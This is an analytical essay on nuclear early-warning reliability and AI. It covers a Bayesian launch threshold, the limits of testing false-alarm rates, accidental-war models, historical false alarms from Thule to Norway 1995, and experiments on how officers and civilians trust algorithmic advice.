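Let p be the probability of an attack after the alarm. Let F be the cost of acting on a false alarm, and M the cost of failing to act on a real one, each compared with making the right choice. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and not acting has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

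p > F / (F + M)

A leader who considers a mistaken launch nine times as bad as failing to launch during a real attack should therefore launch only if the probability of an attack is above 90 per cent. In the crisis example, alarms from two independent sensors raise that probability to 99.9 per cent, but if the sensors share half their false alarms it reaches only 66 per cent, which is below the threshold. A leader who does not know about the shared false alarms may launch when the chance of a mistake is one in three. If the leader instead considers failing to launch nine times as bad as a mistaken launch, the threshold is 10 per cent, and a single satellite alarm in the crisis would be enough.

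The threshold depends on the action. Marsh points out that bombers need early warning to take off before an attack reaches their bases. A government can recall bombers but not ballistic missiles, so F is smaller for a take-off order than for a missile launch, and a lower probability of attack can justify it. The formula leaves out the option of waiting a few minutes for more evidence, which may be better than either choice if there is time.

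M covers only what the country loses by waiting to launch its missiles. It is easy to overstate M by including the destruction from warheads already on their way, which launching would not stop. M is comparatively small for a state with a secure second-strike capability.

People disagree about how large M is. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) finds that the rapid-launch option does not appreciably benefit national security, which implies an M close to zero and a threshold close to 100 per cent. William Odom, a US Army officer, advised removing launch under attack from the American war plan. According to the National Security Archive, one of his concerns was that explosions from the missiles launched under attack could destroy American missiles arriving later. As a presidential candidate, George W. Bush said that keeping so many weapons on high alert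 might create unacceptable risks of accidental or unauthorised launch.

The main argument for rapid launch is deterrence. An enemy who expects the silos to be empty when the warheads land has less to gain from attacking. This benefit exists before any alarm sounds, and the formula leaves it out because it covers only a single alarm. In a 2010 paper for the Hudson Institute, Ford describes a tension between "Type A" risks, of deliberate nuclear use, and "Type B" risks, of nuclear accidents. Someone who thinks deliberate attack is the greater danger may accept a policy that looks reckless to someone who worries more about accidents. Better warning data would not settle that disagreement, because the two sides differ over how adversaries think and how a leader ought to count the lives on each side.

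### Why the inputs are guesses

Testing can put an upper limit on a system's false-alarm rate, but only slowly. If the probability of a false alarm on any day is q, and days are independent, the probability of n days in a row without a false alarm is (1 − q)ⁿ. For large n, this equals 5 per cent when q is almost exactly 3/n, so after n clean days testers can reject any higher rate with 95 per cent confidence. To show with that confidence that a system gives false alarms on fewer than one day in 10,000, testers therefore need about 30,000 clean days, or 82 years.

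Barrett and colleagues apply the same method to nuclear war. They count 37 years, from 1975 to 2012, in which roughly the same warning systems operated without starting a war. This record rules out only annual probabilities above about 8 per cent, and they concede that many readers will find that limit too high to be useful.

Ten copies of a system could collect 30,000 days of data in about eight years, but those days would count separately only if the copies' errors were independent, and identical software tends to make the same mistakes. Engineers could replay recorded sensor data at high speed, but the recordings would contain only conditions that have already occurred. A major software update would also make earlier results less useful, which is a particular problem for machine-learning systems that developers retrain often.

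Showing that two sensors are independent is even harder. To show that the radar repeats fewer than one in a hundred of the satellite's false alarms, testers would need about 300 satellite false alarms that the radar did not repeat. At one false alarm every 1,000 days, collecting them would take about 820 years. Engineers can feed artificial false signals into the system instead, but this tests only the mistakes they have thought of.

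Nobody can test the detection rate in this way, since confirming a rate of 99 per cent would take about 300 real attacks without a miss. Test firings show whether a satellite can detect a missile's exhaust, but not how the whole system would respond to hundreds of missiles, decoys, jamming and explosions. Developers must instead use simulated attacks, which reflect their own assumptions about what an enemy would do, and an enemy who wanted to avoid detection would try something else. If the same simulator supplies both the training and the test cases, software can also score well by learning the simulator's quirks.

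Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) note in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that rule-based systems often perform poorly in situations their programmers did not foresee. They describe a different weakness in neural networks, which an adversary can fool with specially prepared data into giving a wrong answer with high confidence. In 2019 this problem had no known solution. An adversary who attacked a warning system this way would partly control its false-alarm rate, and no amount of testing under ordinary conditions would measure that rate.

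Military caution may reduce these dangers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that modern militaries test their systems strictly, and that a key obstacle to the American military adopting AI is how hard it is to fully validate in critical systems. But testing can also reassure people too much. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, Hayes (2026) argues that the American methods for estimating the reliability of nuclear weapons and command procedures may give commanders false confidence. He writes about delivering weapons and controlling forces rather than the accuracy of warnings, but reliability figures for warning software could have the same effect.

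We can learn little about the base rate from history. There has been no nuclear missile attack in sixty years, or about 22,000 days, but if the risk was constant, that rules out only rates above roughly one attack in 7,300 days. At that upper limit, an alarm from the invented satellite would have about a 12 per cent chance of being true, compared with 0.1 per cent at one attack in a million days. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* draws on data on combat deaths in past wars for the prior probability of war, but none of those wars involved an exchange of nuclear missiles. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats all these probabilities as degrees of belief and warns that they may be "fuzzy" when the evidence behind them is thin. An honest adviser might therefore give a president a wide range instead of a single percentage.

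A crisis can change the false-alarm rate as well as the base rate. Military exercises, moving launchers and jamming may all produce unfamiliar readings, so a false-alarm rate measured in quiet years may no longer apply. Suppose the base rate rises to one in a thousand, but false alarms also become ten times as common, occurring on one day in 100. The likelihood ratio falls to 99, and an alarm is about 9 per cent likely to be true. An officer who raises the base rate to reflect the enemy's intentions but keeps the old false-alarm rate will put that probability at about 50 per cent and trust the alarm far too much.

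### Models of accidental nuclear war

Since the 1980s, researchers have tried to calculate how often false alarms might lead to war. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, compared four American policies: launch on impact, launch on attack assessment, launch under attack and launch on warning. For each policy, they proposed a way to calculate the probability of an accidental strike and the probability of being unable to respond because the command system had malfunctioned or an attack had destroyed part of the forces. Including both errors in one model let readers compare what a faster policy gained with what it risked. The model included the steps needed to authorise a launch, but Paté-Cornell and Neu described its treatment of surviving second-strike forces as very crude. This is a serious limitation because those forces largely determine how dangerous it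 is to wait.

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) concluded from NORAD's data in *Accidental Nuclear War* that, under launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. Marsh had already criticised earlier work by Sennott and Crissey for counting as a false alarm every conference that NORAD called to evaluate a possible threat. NORAD also called these conferences for real Soviet test launches, and Marsh attributed the growing number of conferences partly to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet testing and new criteria for calling them. She also objected that the earlier model made retaliation automatic whenever staff failed to resolve an alarm in time. In her own model, accidental war was improbable under launch under attack but significantly more likely under launch on warning.

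Barrett and colleagues used the same American records but did not assume that retaliation was automatic. NORAD staff held a Missile Display Conference to examine a possible threat, a Threat Assessment Conference if a second kind of sensor seemed to confirm it, and a Missile Attack Conference, which included the President, if they were highly confident that the attack was real. From 1977 to 1983 there were 999 Missile Display Conferences and six Threat Assessment Conferences, and the United States is not known to have held any Missile Attack Conferences. The model multiplies the rate of false alarms by the probability that each reaches the President and the probability that a leader then launches. It does this for quiet periods, for crises, and for false alarms that a terrorist nuclear attack might cause, then adds the results.

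Time matters in the model because staff may not resolve an alarm before the deadline for launching. Barrett and colleagues assume that the probability of an alarm remaining unresolved falls exponentially as the available time grows. Their central estimate of the average time to resolve a low-level alarm is 3.5 minutes. They estimate that an American decision on land-based missiles under launch on warning has about 20 minutes available, which would leave about 0.3 per cent of alarms unresolved. For submarine missiles, their central estimate is 3.25 minutes, which would leave about 40 per cent unresolved.

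They ran the model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The table gives the annual probability that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a false alarm.

| Result | Leaders might launch in quiet periods or crises | Leaders would launch only in crises |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

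Several of the model's assumptions are weak. It treats Russian systems and procedures as equivalent to American ones, and it applies false-alarm rates from 1977 to 1983 to a period decades later. It assumes that crises most likely occur once in 50 years and last 13 to 30 days. It also assumes that false alarms arrive at random and that most inputs are independent, so it could miss the shared errors that fusion software might create. Barrett and colleagues advise giving more weight to the ranges and general trends than to particular values. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) presents a later model that covers 14 routes to war and draws on 60 historical incidents.

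The assumption about how likely leaders are to launch has the least evidence. Barrett and colleagues found one relevant case for quiet periods, the 1995 incident in which Russian leaders considered a response to a Norwegian scientific rocket and did not launch. Their statistical rule turns that single case into an average launch probability of one in three. They found no relevant case for crises, so they treated every probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. Yet the launch probability was among the inputs that contributed most to the uncertainty of the results.

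The model is also a reason for caution about claims that AI will make nuclear war less likely by reducing false alarms. When Barrett and colleagues lowered the false-alarm rate, the estimated risk fell by a smaller proportion. Fewer past alarms meant less evidence that staff stop them before they reach the President, so the estimated chance of each remaining alarm getting through was higher. That increase comes from the statistical method, not from observing how people behave. Officers who rarely see a false alarm might examine the next one more carefully, or they might be quicker to believe it.

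## What did people do when warning systems were wrong?

Five false alarms between 1960 and 1995 are the best-known evidence of how people behave when nuclear warning systems fail. In each case the people in charge rejected the warning, or waited long enough to find out it was wrong. American officials wrote memos about the 1979 and 1980 alarms within days, and two senators investigated. The Soviet and Russian alarms are known mainly from what participants said afterwards.

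| Alarm | What the system reported | Cause | Furthest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960, Greenland | A massive Soviet missile attack | Radar echoes from the rising moon | Disputed |
| November 1979, NORAD | An all-out Soviet missile attack | Test data on the live display | Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off |
| June 1980, NORAD | Changing numbers of Soviet missiles | A faulty computer chip | Bomber crews started their engines, and a regional command plane took off |
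| September 1983, near Moscow | Five American missiles | Sunlight reflected from clouds | Disputed |
| January 1995, Russia | A possible missile off Norway | A scientific rocket | President Yeltsin opened his nuclear briefcase |

### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the new radar at Thule reported an attack to NORAD with 99.9 per cent certainty, according to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015). The Air Force had chosen Thule as the first of three sites for watching the Arctic, according to Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS*. The radar was working, but it had detected the moon rising over the horizon where Soviet missiles would appear. Its designers had not thought about the moon, so the 99.9 per cent figure could reflect only the possibilities they had considered.

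The staff had no second kind of sensor to check the radar against, because American warning satellites did not enter service until about a decade later. They had to judge from what they knew about the radar and world politics. In a popular version of the story, an officer asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was, and learned that he was in New York for a UN meeting.

How seriously staff took the alarm is uncertain. Wright found some accounts of staff calmly checking the system and others of a "sense of panic". Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* repeats a claim that NORAD went to its maximum alert level. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which includes excerpts from a formerly secret official history, describes an alarm that staff quickly recognized as false.

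### Test data on the live display

By the late 1970s NORAD's staff were used to dismissing alarms. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted 78 conferences in 1979 about detections that might have threatened North America, in addition to 1,544 routine ones. Zbigniew Brzezinski (1978), President Carter's national security adviser, told Carter in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* that there had been seven false alarms since 1960, evidently using a much narrower definition. He wrote that the NORAD commander's confidence that an attack was under way had been "no" every time.

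Staff did not always follow the rules for passing alarms upwards. On 3 October 1979, a West Coast radar reported "with high confidence" that a submarine-launched missile would land off Oregon. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, joined the emergency call at four in the morning. Odom wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have brought Brzezinski and the Defense Secretary into a higher-level call. Staff considered doing so. The object turned out to be part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2022) reports that Odom called the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

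Five weeks later, on 9 November, NORAD's screens showed what *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes as the unmistakable pattern of an all-out attack. Software designed to simulate a Soviet attack convincingly, for testing NORAD's computers, had somehow reached the live display.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the response in a memo to Carter, released in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false and began their alert procedures. But the satellites and some radars also sent data to the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC) without going through NORAD's computers. Officers there noticed contradictions in less than a minute. The NORAD display showed more than 200 missiles from submarines, but the radars that should have seen them were working normally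 and detected none. A conference of the command posts judged the attack false in under six minutes.

Other accounts are less reassuring. A later National Security Archive posting says that NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles. But NORAD officers told Senator Gary Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start. Brown also assured Carter that no American nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists and Kimball (2019) write that missile and bomber forces did. Brown was closer to the events, but he was also supplying points to reassure Congress, the press and allies. Nobody disputes that ten fighters took off, or that the president's airborne command post took off without him.

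After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. However, newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, and many accounts still repeat this. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but its request was turned down for lack of funds.

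### The faulty chip

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a SAC display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, where officers saw no launches. SAC's display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Soon the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles as well.

According to Hart and Goldwater, officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong because the sensors had detected nothing, the sequence of launches made no sense for a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The error came from a failed chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no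 display of what their own equipment was sending.

SAC's bomber crews had already started their engines. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) explained to Carter that bombers on the ground had to prepare for take-off at any sign of missiles, however unlikely the attack looked. An officer could therefore doubt the warning and still have to act on it. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) passed on, the president's airborne command post also taxied into position and stopped there when the missiles disappeared from the Pentagon's screens.

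The Pentagon's duty officer then called a higher-level conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But calling that conference required an airborne command post in the Pacific to prepare for take-off, and the plane took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. SAC received false warnings again, and its crews started their engines for the second time in four days. Afterwards NORAD added a display of its outgoing messages, and SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers under most conditions. The cause was still not certain in July, when Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect chip fail again.

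Brzezinski seems to have come closer to believing an alarm than the officers on duty did. He told Robert Gates, a former National Security Council staff member, that Odom woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. In this account, Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back and told Odom to confirm that SAC was launching its planes. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call the President, Odom reported that the other warning systems had detected nothing.

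Gates and the National Security Archive date the call to Brzezinski to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better. The alarm that night began shortly before three, and a chip replacing zeros with 2s could produce the number 2,200, though not 250. Brown wrote that military officers had recognised the June error within two or three minutes. If Brzezinski's story belongs to that night, the alarm reached the White House faster than the officers' doubts did.

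### Petrov's five missiles

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the computers at Serpukhov-15, a bunker outside Moscow, reported that an American missile was on its way. They soon reported four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, was responsible for monitoring the satellites and passing warnings up the chain of command.

According to Physics Today, Petrov later said he doubted the warning mainly because he expected a real American attack to involve a barrage of missiles, not five, and because he did not trust the satellites. Ground radar also showed nothing, but it could not have detected missiles until some minutes after the satellites, so at first he had no independent check. He told The Washington Post about "a funny feeling in my gut", in an article that the National Security Archive has posted.

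His first reason was good in Bayesian terms, since a real attack was unlikely to produce an alarm of only five missiles. But it depended on a guess about American plans, and a small strike aimed at Soviet leaders might have looked much the same. The satellites had only detected light, and the computer displayed an inference from it, a missile launch. One proposal is therefore for future systems to display "flash" instead of "launch".

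Sources differ on whether Petrov told his superiors about the alarm. According to the Washington Post, he decided not to notify them of what seemed to him a false report. Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77* says he reported the alarm to them as false.

Experts also disagree about what would have happened if Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack. He had no authority to launch missiles. Blair believed that Soviet leaders, told of an attack and given a couple of minutes to respond, would have decided to retaliate. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, counts at least three further stages of assessment and decision after Petrov, according to the encyclopaedia article *Stanislav Petrov*. Podvig's account makes it unlikely that one officer prevented a war. But the people at those later stages would have started from Petrov's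 judgement, and he told the BBC that "nobody would have said a word against it". They never had to assess a warning that he had endorsed, so the record cannot settle the question.

### The computer that measured Soviet weakness

In those years Soviet leaders were also using a computer program to judge how likely an American attack was. It was called VRYAN, after the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack", and The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* dates it to 1979. The program used intelligence about the two countries, not launch detection, to score Soviet strength relative to the United States, on the theory that Washington would be more tempted to attack if the Soviet Union fell too far behind.

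The main public source on VRYAN is the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a declassified review of American intelligence on the period. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes its finding that during the war scare the Soviets were "highly dependent on a computer model". The model had a database of "over 40,000 weighted elements", each counted according to how important the analysts thought it was. The Soviet analysts had no past nuclear surprise attacks to learn the right weights from, so they had to use their own judgement, and combining the elements into a single number could make their assumptions look like a measurement.

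The people who collected the intelligence could also distort the result. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, later said that officers abroad felt obliged to report alarming signs they themselves did not believe. A model cannot correct for this if its users treat such reports as independent evidence.

Leaders who believed VRYAN would have already thought an attack more likely when they judged a satellite alarm. It is harder to establish how much the program caused their fear. *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study, says the KGB used a computer program for an assessment in early 1981, at the start of the war scare. In December 1983, the CIA argued that Moscow was "playing up the 'war danger'" and did not expect a military confrontation soon, according to a document released by the National Security Archive. The 1990 review concluded instead that the fear was genuine. Even if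 that is right, the leaders had other reasons to be afraid, and VRYAN may have confirmed a belief they already held.

### A rocket from Norway

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the message did not reach the radar operators. The rocket was bigger than earlier ones, and on Russian radar its early flight looked like that of a missile fired from an American submarine. A single missile made little sense as an all-out attack, but it could have been the first shot of one, meant to explode high in the atmosphere and blind Russian radars.

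The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The briefcase connected him to his commanders but did not itself launch anything. After a few minutes of tracking, the operators could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia, which was the best independent evidence that the alarm was false. Relations with Washington were also fairly good, so Yeltsin had little reason to expect an attack.

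How close Russia came to launching is disputed. Yeltsin's public remarks are the main evidence that he was involved, and no declassified Russian record shows what the warning staff told him or how seriously he took it. Still, this is the only one of the five alarms known to have reached a head of state while the outcome was uncertain.

### When air-defence crews acted on the wrong picture

People have acted on false warnings in air defence, which is a proxy for nuclear warning but involves conventional weapons and even less time to decide. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army used the Patriot missile system, whose software classifies the objects its radar tracks. On 23 March, the system classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and a Patriot crew shot it down, killing both airmen. The crew had checked for the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft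 and received none. They thought they were the target, had about a minute to decide, and lacked full communications with other units that might have corrected them. On 2 April, the system classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and Patriot missiles destroyed it, killing the pilot.

The cruiser USS *Vincennes* had correct data when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Its Aegis air-defence system recorded that the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian identification signal. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, told the captain that it was a fighter descending towards the ship. Investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led crew members to misread the data. The system's design also contributed to the error, because the ship's large screens did not show altitude.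 The crew had to read it from smaller displays and work out for themselves whether the aircraft was climbing.

Kahn and colleagues compare the Patriot and Aegis systems and trace part of the difference to how the Army and the Navy approached automation. A general instruction to rely more on human judgement might have helped over Iraq, because the Patriot crews needed more reason to doubt the computer. It would not have saved Flight 655, because the *Vincennes* crew needed to believe the computer.

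### Does human judgement deserve the credit?

American officials concluded from the alarms of 1979 and 1980 that people would prevent a mistaken war. Brown told Carter that human safeguards would "catch all false-alerts no matter how they are generated". Edmund Muskie, the Secretary of State, told the Soviet ambassador that false signals posed no danger of war because of the "interposition of human judgment".

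The officers at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon relied on good evidence as well as their own judgement. In both 1979 and 1980, computers and communications equipment produced the false warnings, and data taken directly from the sensors contradicted them. If every command post had received only NORAD's processed data, the officers would have had much less reason to doubt the realistic but false attack displayed in November 1979.

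The nuclear record also has a selection problem. If a false alarm had started a full-scale nuclear war, there might be no one left to record it, so the alarms we can study are bound to look like successes. The air-defence record does not have this problem, because survivors can investigate the errors. It includes fatal mistakes in both directions.

Even without this problem, five good outcomes would not prove much. If each alarm independently had a 45 per cent chance of leading to war, all five would still end well about 5 per cent of the time, so these cases alone cannot rule out a failure rate of almost half. Including the many minor alarms would lower that figure, but staff dismissed most of those easily, so they are weak evidence of how people would handle a convincing one.

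The records are incomplete too. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false information sent out by its computers and communications equipment, although its spokesmen thought such errors might occur two or three times a year. A false alert on 28 May 1980 became public only in 2012. Odom wanted an outside commission to investigate the June alarms because, he wrote in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, the military "cannot be left to review the problems alone".

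The warnings were also easier to doubt because people knew these systems made mistakes. Petrov distrusted his satellites, and American officers held conferences about possible threats more than once a week.

The low base rate of attacks also helped. The American alarms in the table all came outside an acute military crisis, when an alarm was almost certain to be false. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied these incidents, argued that officials might have been more nervous and launched bombers, or worse, if relations with Moscow had been more tense or Soviet missile tests had coincided with an alarm. The autumn of 1983 was more dangerous, but even then a sudden attack was improbable on any particular night.

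An officer who automatically called every alarm false would have been right in all five cases, so these cases cannot show whether the people involved were good at telling false alarms from real attacks or merely inclined to disbelieve alarms. Hart and Goldwater raised a related question about June 1980, when an "air of confusion" followed the discovery that the data were wrong. They asked whether the same controllers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first.

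## Do officers and civilians trust algorithmic advice too much or too little?

Every alarm in the Cold War record was false, so the record cannot show whether people who dismissed alarms used good judgement or were in the habit of disbelieving them. Experimenters can distinguish the two by controlling when the machine is right, but not all experiments do this. The larger experiments all used substitutes for nuclear warning, in which participants identified aircraft, approved or refused strikes, or rated imaginary weapons in a questionnaire. Only some workshops and one small experiment with students dealt directly with nuclear decisions.

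American cadets rarely followed wrong advice from an AI, and Israeli military personnel were more wary of AI than of human analysts. But students who received a false AI warning of a missile launch were much more willing to strike first. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things.

### Identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment, conducted in 2022 with about 9,000 adults. Polling companies recruited roughly 1,000 people in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples covered only city-dwellers.

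Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's, judging by the shape of its wings and tail. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. Then they judged ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and with some features partly or completely hidden. After they gave their first answer for an aircraft, a "team member" usually offered an opinion, and they could keep their answer or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the team member was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

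Participants switched their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They switched more often for a human than for an AI when the adviser was fully trained, but more often for an AI when the adviser was still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer an algorithm to a person even when the algorithm is only partly tested, if the person is only partly trained.

Participants did little better than chance in practice, getting an average of 2.65 of the five aircraft right, or 53 per cent, when guessing would have given 50 per cent. Those who got none right later switched their answers on AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got all five right. Someone who is close to guessing has little to lose by deferring to an adviser, so this kind of reliance isn't obviously a mistake.

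Switching also varied with people's knowledge and experience of AI. The estimated rate was 20 per cent for those with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent in the middle, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this curve as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate what they know. But some switches corrected wrong answers. Among people who had done badly when practising, about half the switches were improvements for those who knew little about AI, rising to nearly 70 per cent for those who knew most. The switching rate alone therefore can't show whether people relied on the AI too much.

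### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Before the study, they thought officers might rely on machines because speed matters in battle, or might be more careful because of their training.

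| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Stated trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, share of trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Adjusted probability of following wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets expressed slightly more trust in AI than the civilians but followed its mistakes less than half as often. The single trust score also obscures how mixed their attitudes were. They were more enthusiastic than the civilians about the benefits of AI, but more of them disagreed than agreed that it is more accurate than humans, by about 7 percentage points, while the civilians agreed by a margin of about 27 points.

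Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, and they hardly distinguished between humans and AI. The civilians' behaviour did not vary significantly with either factor. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. But the advice was right about half the time under either description, so the description did not indicate accuracy in this experiment. Relying on a claim about testing, as the cadets did, is sensible if the testers are honest and competent, but it would also make an officer vulnerable to an inflated claim about new warning software, whose real error rates testers can hardly establish.

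### What the percentages count

The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent figures are shares of all the easier rounds in which an AI gave advice, 516 for the cadets and 1,592 for the civilians. About half of those rounds had no wrong advice to follow because the AI was right. The adjusted figures are about twice as high because they come from a statistical model of 870 rounds in which the AI was wrong. The model accounts for age, sex, practice score, and participants' knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. Its 95 per cent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the civilians.

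Even the adjusted figures probably understate how persuasive the AI was, because the 870 rounds appear to include some in which the participant's first answer was already wrong and the wrong advice simply matched it. If first answers were as accurate as during practice and exactly half the advice was wrong, wrong advice would have contradicted a correct first answer in about 200 of the cadets' rounds and 410 of the civilians'. The cadets switched to the wrong answer in 20 rounds and the civilians in 143, or about 10 per cent and 35 per cent of those rounds. These rates are rough, but they are closer to what a warning centre needs to know, which is how often wrong advice leads an officer to abandon a correct judgement.

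The 44.4 and 45.1 per cent rates for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret, because they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a participant's correct first answer and the participant sensibly kept it. Kahn and colleagues describe their analysis as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. But the design would produce about 524 easy rounds with AI advice for the cadets and 1,560 for the civilians, almost exactly the numbers they analysed, and advice that was right half the time would have contradicted only about half of the first answers. By the same rough arithmetic, rounds in which the AI agreed would make up about 200 of the cadets' 229 rejections and 410 of the civilians' 718. If so, we can learn little about algorithm aversion from the similarity of the two groups' rates, or from the finding that aversion was far more common than automation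 bias in both.

Even a genuine refusal may not show distrust of the algorithm, because, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, a person may stick to an answer out of confidence in it. Refusal is also hard to call aversion when the adviser is right only half the time. A cadet who could identify 77 per cent of aircraft alone would have fallen to 50 per cent by always deferring to the adviser, although participants had no way of knowing how accurate it was.

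The paper also gives two sets of overall switching rates. The text has 6.5 per cent for cadets and 11.6 per cent for civilians, while the summary tables have 14 and 23 per cent. Cadets switched much less often than civilians in both, so the direction of the difference is safer to quote than its size.

It is unclear how much of the difference is due to military training. The cadets were much better at identifying aircraft before any advice arrived, and people who can see the right answer are harder to mislead. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill too crudely to remove its influence completely. The cadets also knew more about AI, were more often men, and lived in one country instead of nine. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 volunteered, and they received a small bonus in course marks for taking part.

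The three years between the surveys matter because ChatGPT appeared during them. Kahn and colleagues argue that the task doesn't depend on technological knowledge and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little, but they accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI comes from being surveyed later. A comparison with American civilian students in 2025 would have been much cleaner. The experiment is decent evidence that these cadets were harder to mislead than those civilians, but it only weakly supports any explanation of the difference, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training was the cause.

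### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The Israeli study *Black Box Warfare* (2026) came closer to real military work. Researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI system used to propose targets, then tested it with 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. According to the abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* by the security specialist Schneier (2026), they found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property).

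The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* explains that the team set out to learn whether decision-makers would defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the team found no automation bias. Participants instead approved strikes more readily when human intelligence officers supplied the information than when the AI system did.

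According to the abstract, explanatory features "reduced" aversion, while Shereshevsky writes that more detail eliminated the gap between AI and human sources. A reader's summary below Schneier's post adds that the second experiment supplied three pieces of source data with each proposed strike. Closing the gap is not necessarily an improvement, because explanations could lead people to approve more of the AI's proposed strikes without getting better at telling good ones from bad.

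The comparison here is with a human adviser, whereas at West Point it was with the correct answer. A lower approval rate for AI counts as aversion only if the AI is as credible as the human analysts, and approval rates alone cannot establish that. Some participants may have had good reasons to be cautious about a machine that could not explain itself.

The finding also seems to conflict with reports from Gaza. Another reader of Schneier's post quotes a passage, attributed to the paper, about Lavender, an Israeli system that identified more than 37,000 people as targets. According to the passage, operators reportedly approved some suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. The reader wonders whether personnel in the study behaved differently because researchers were watching. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender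 reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

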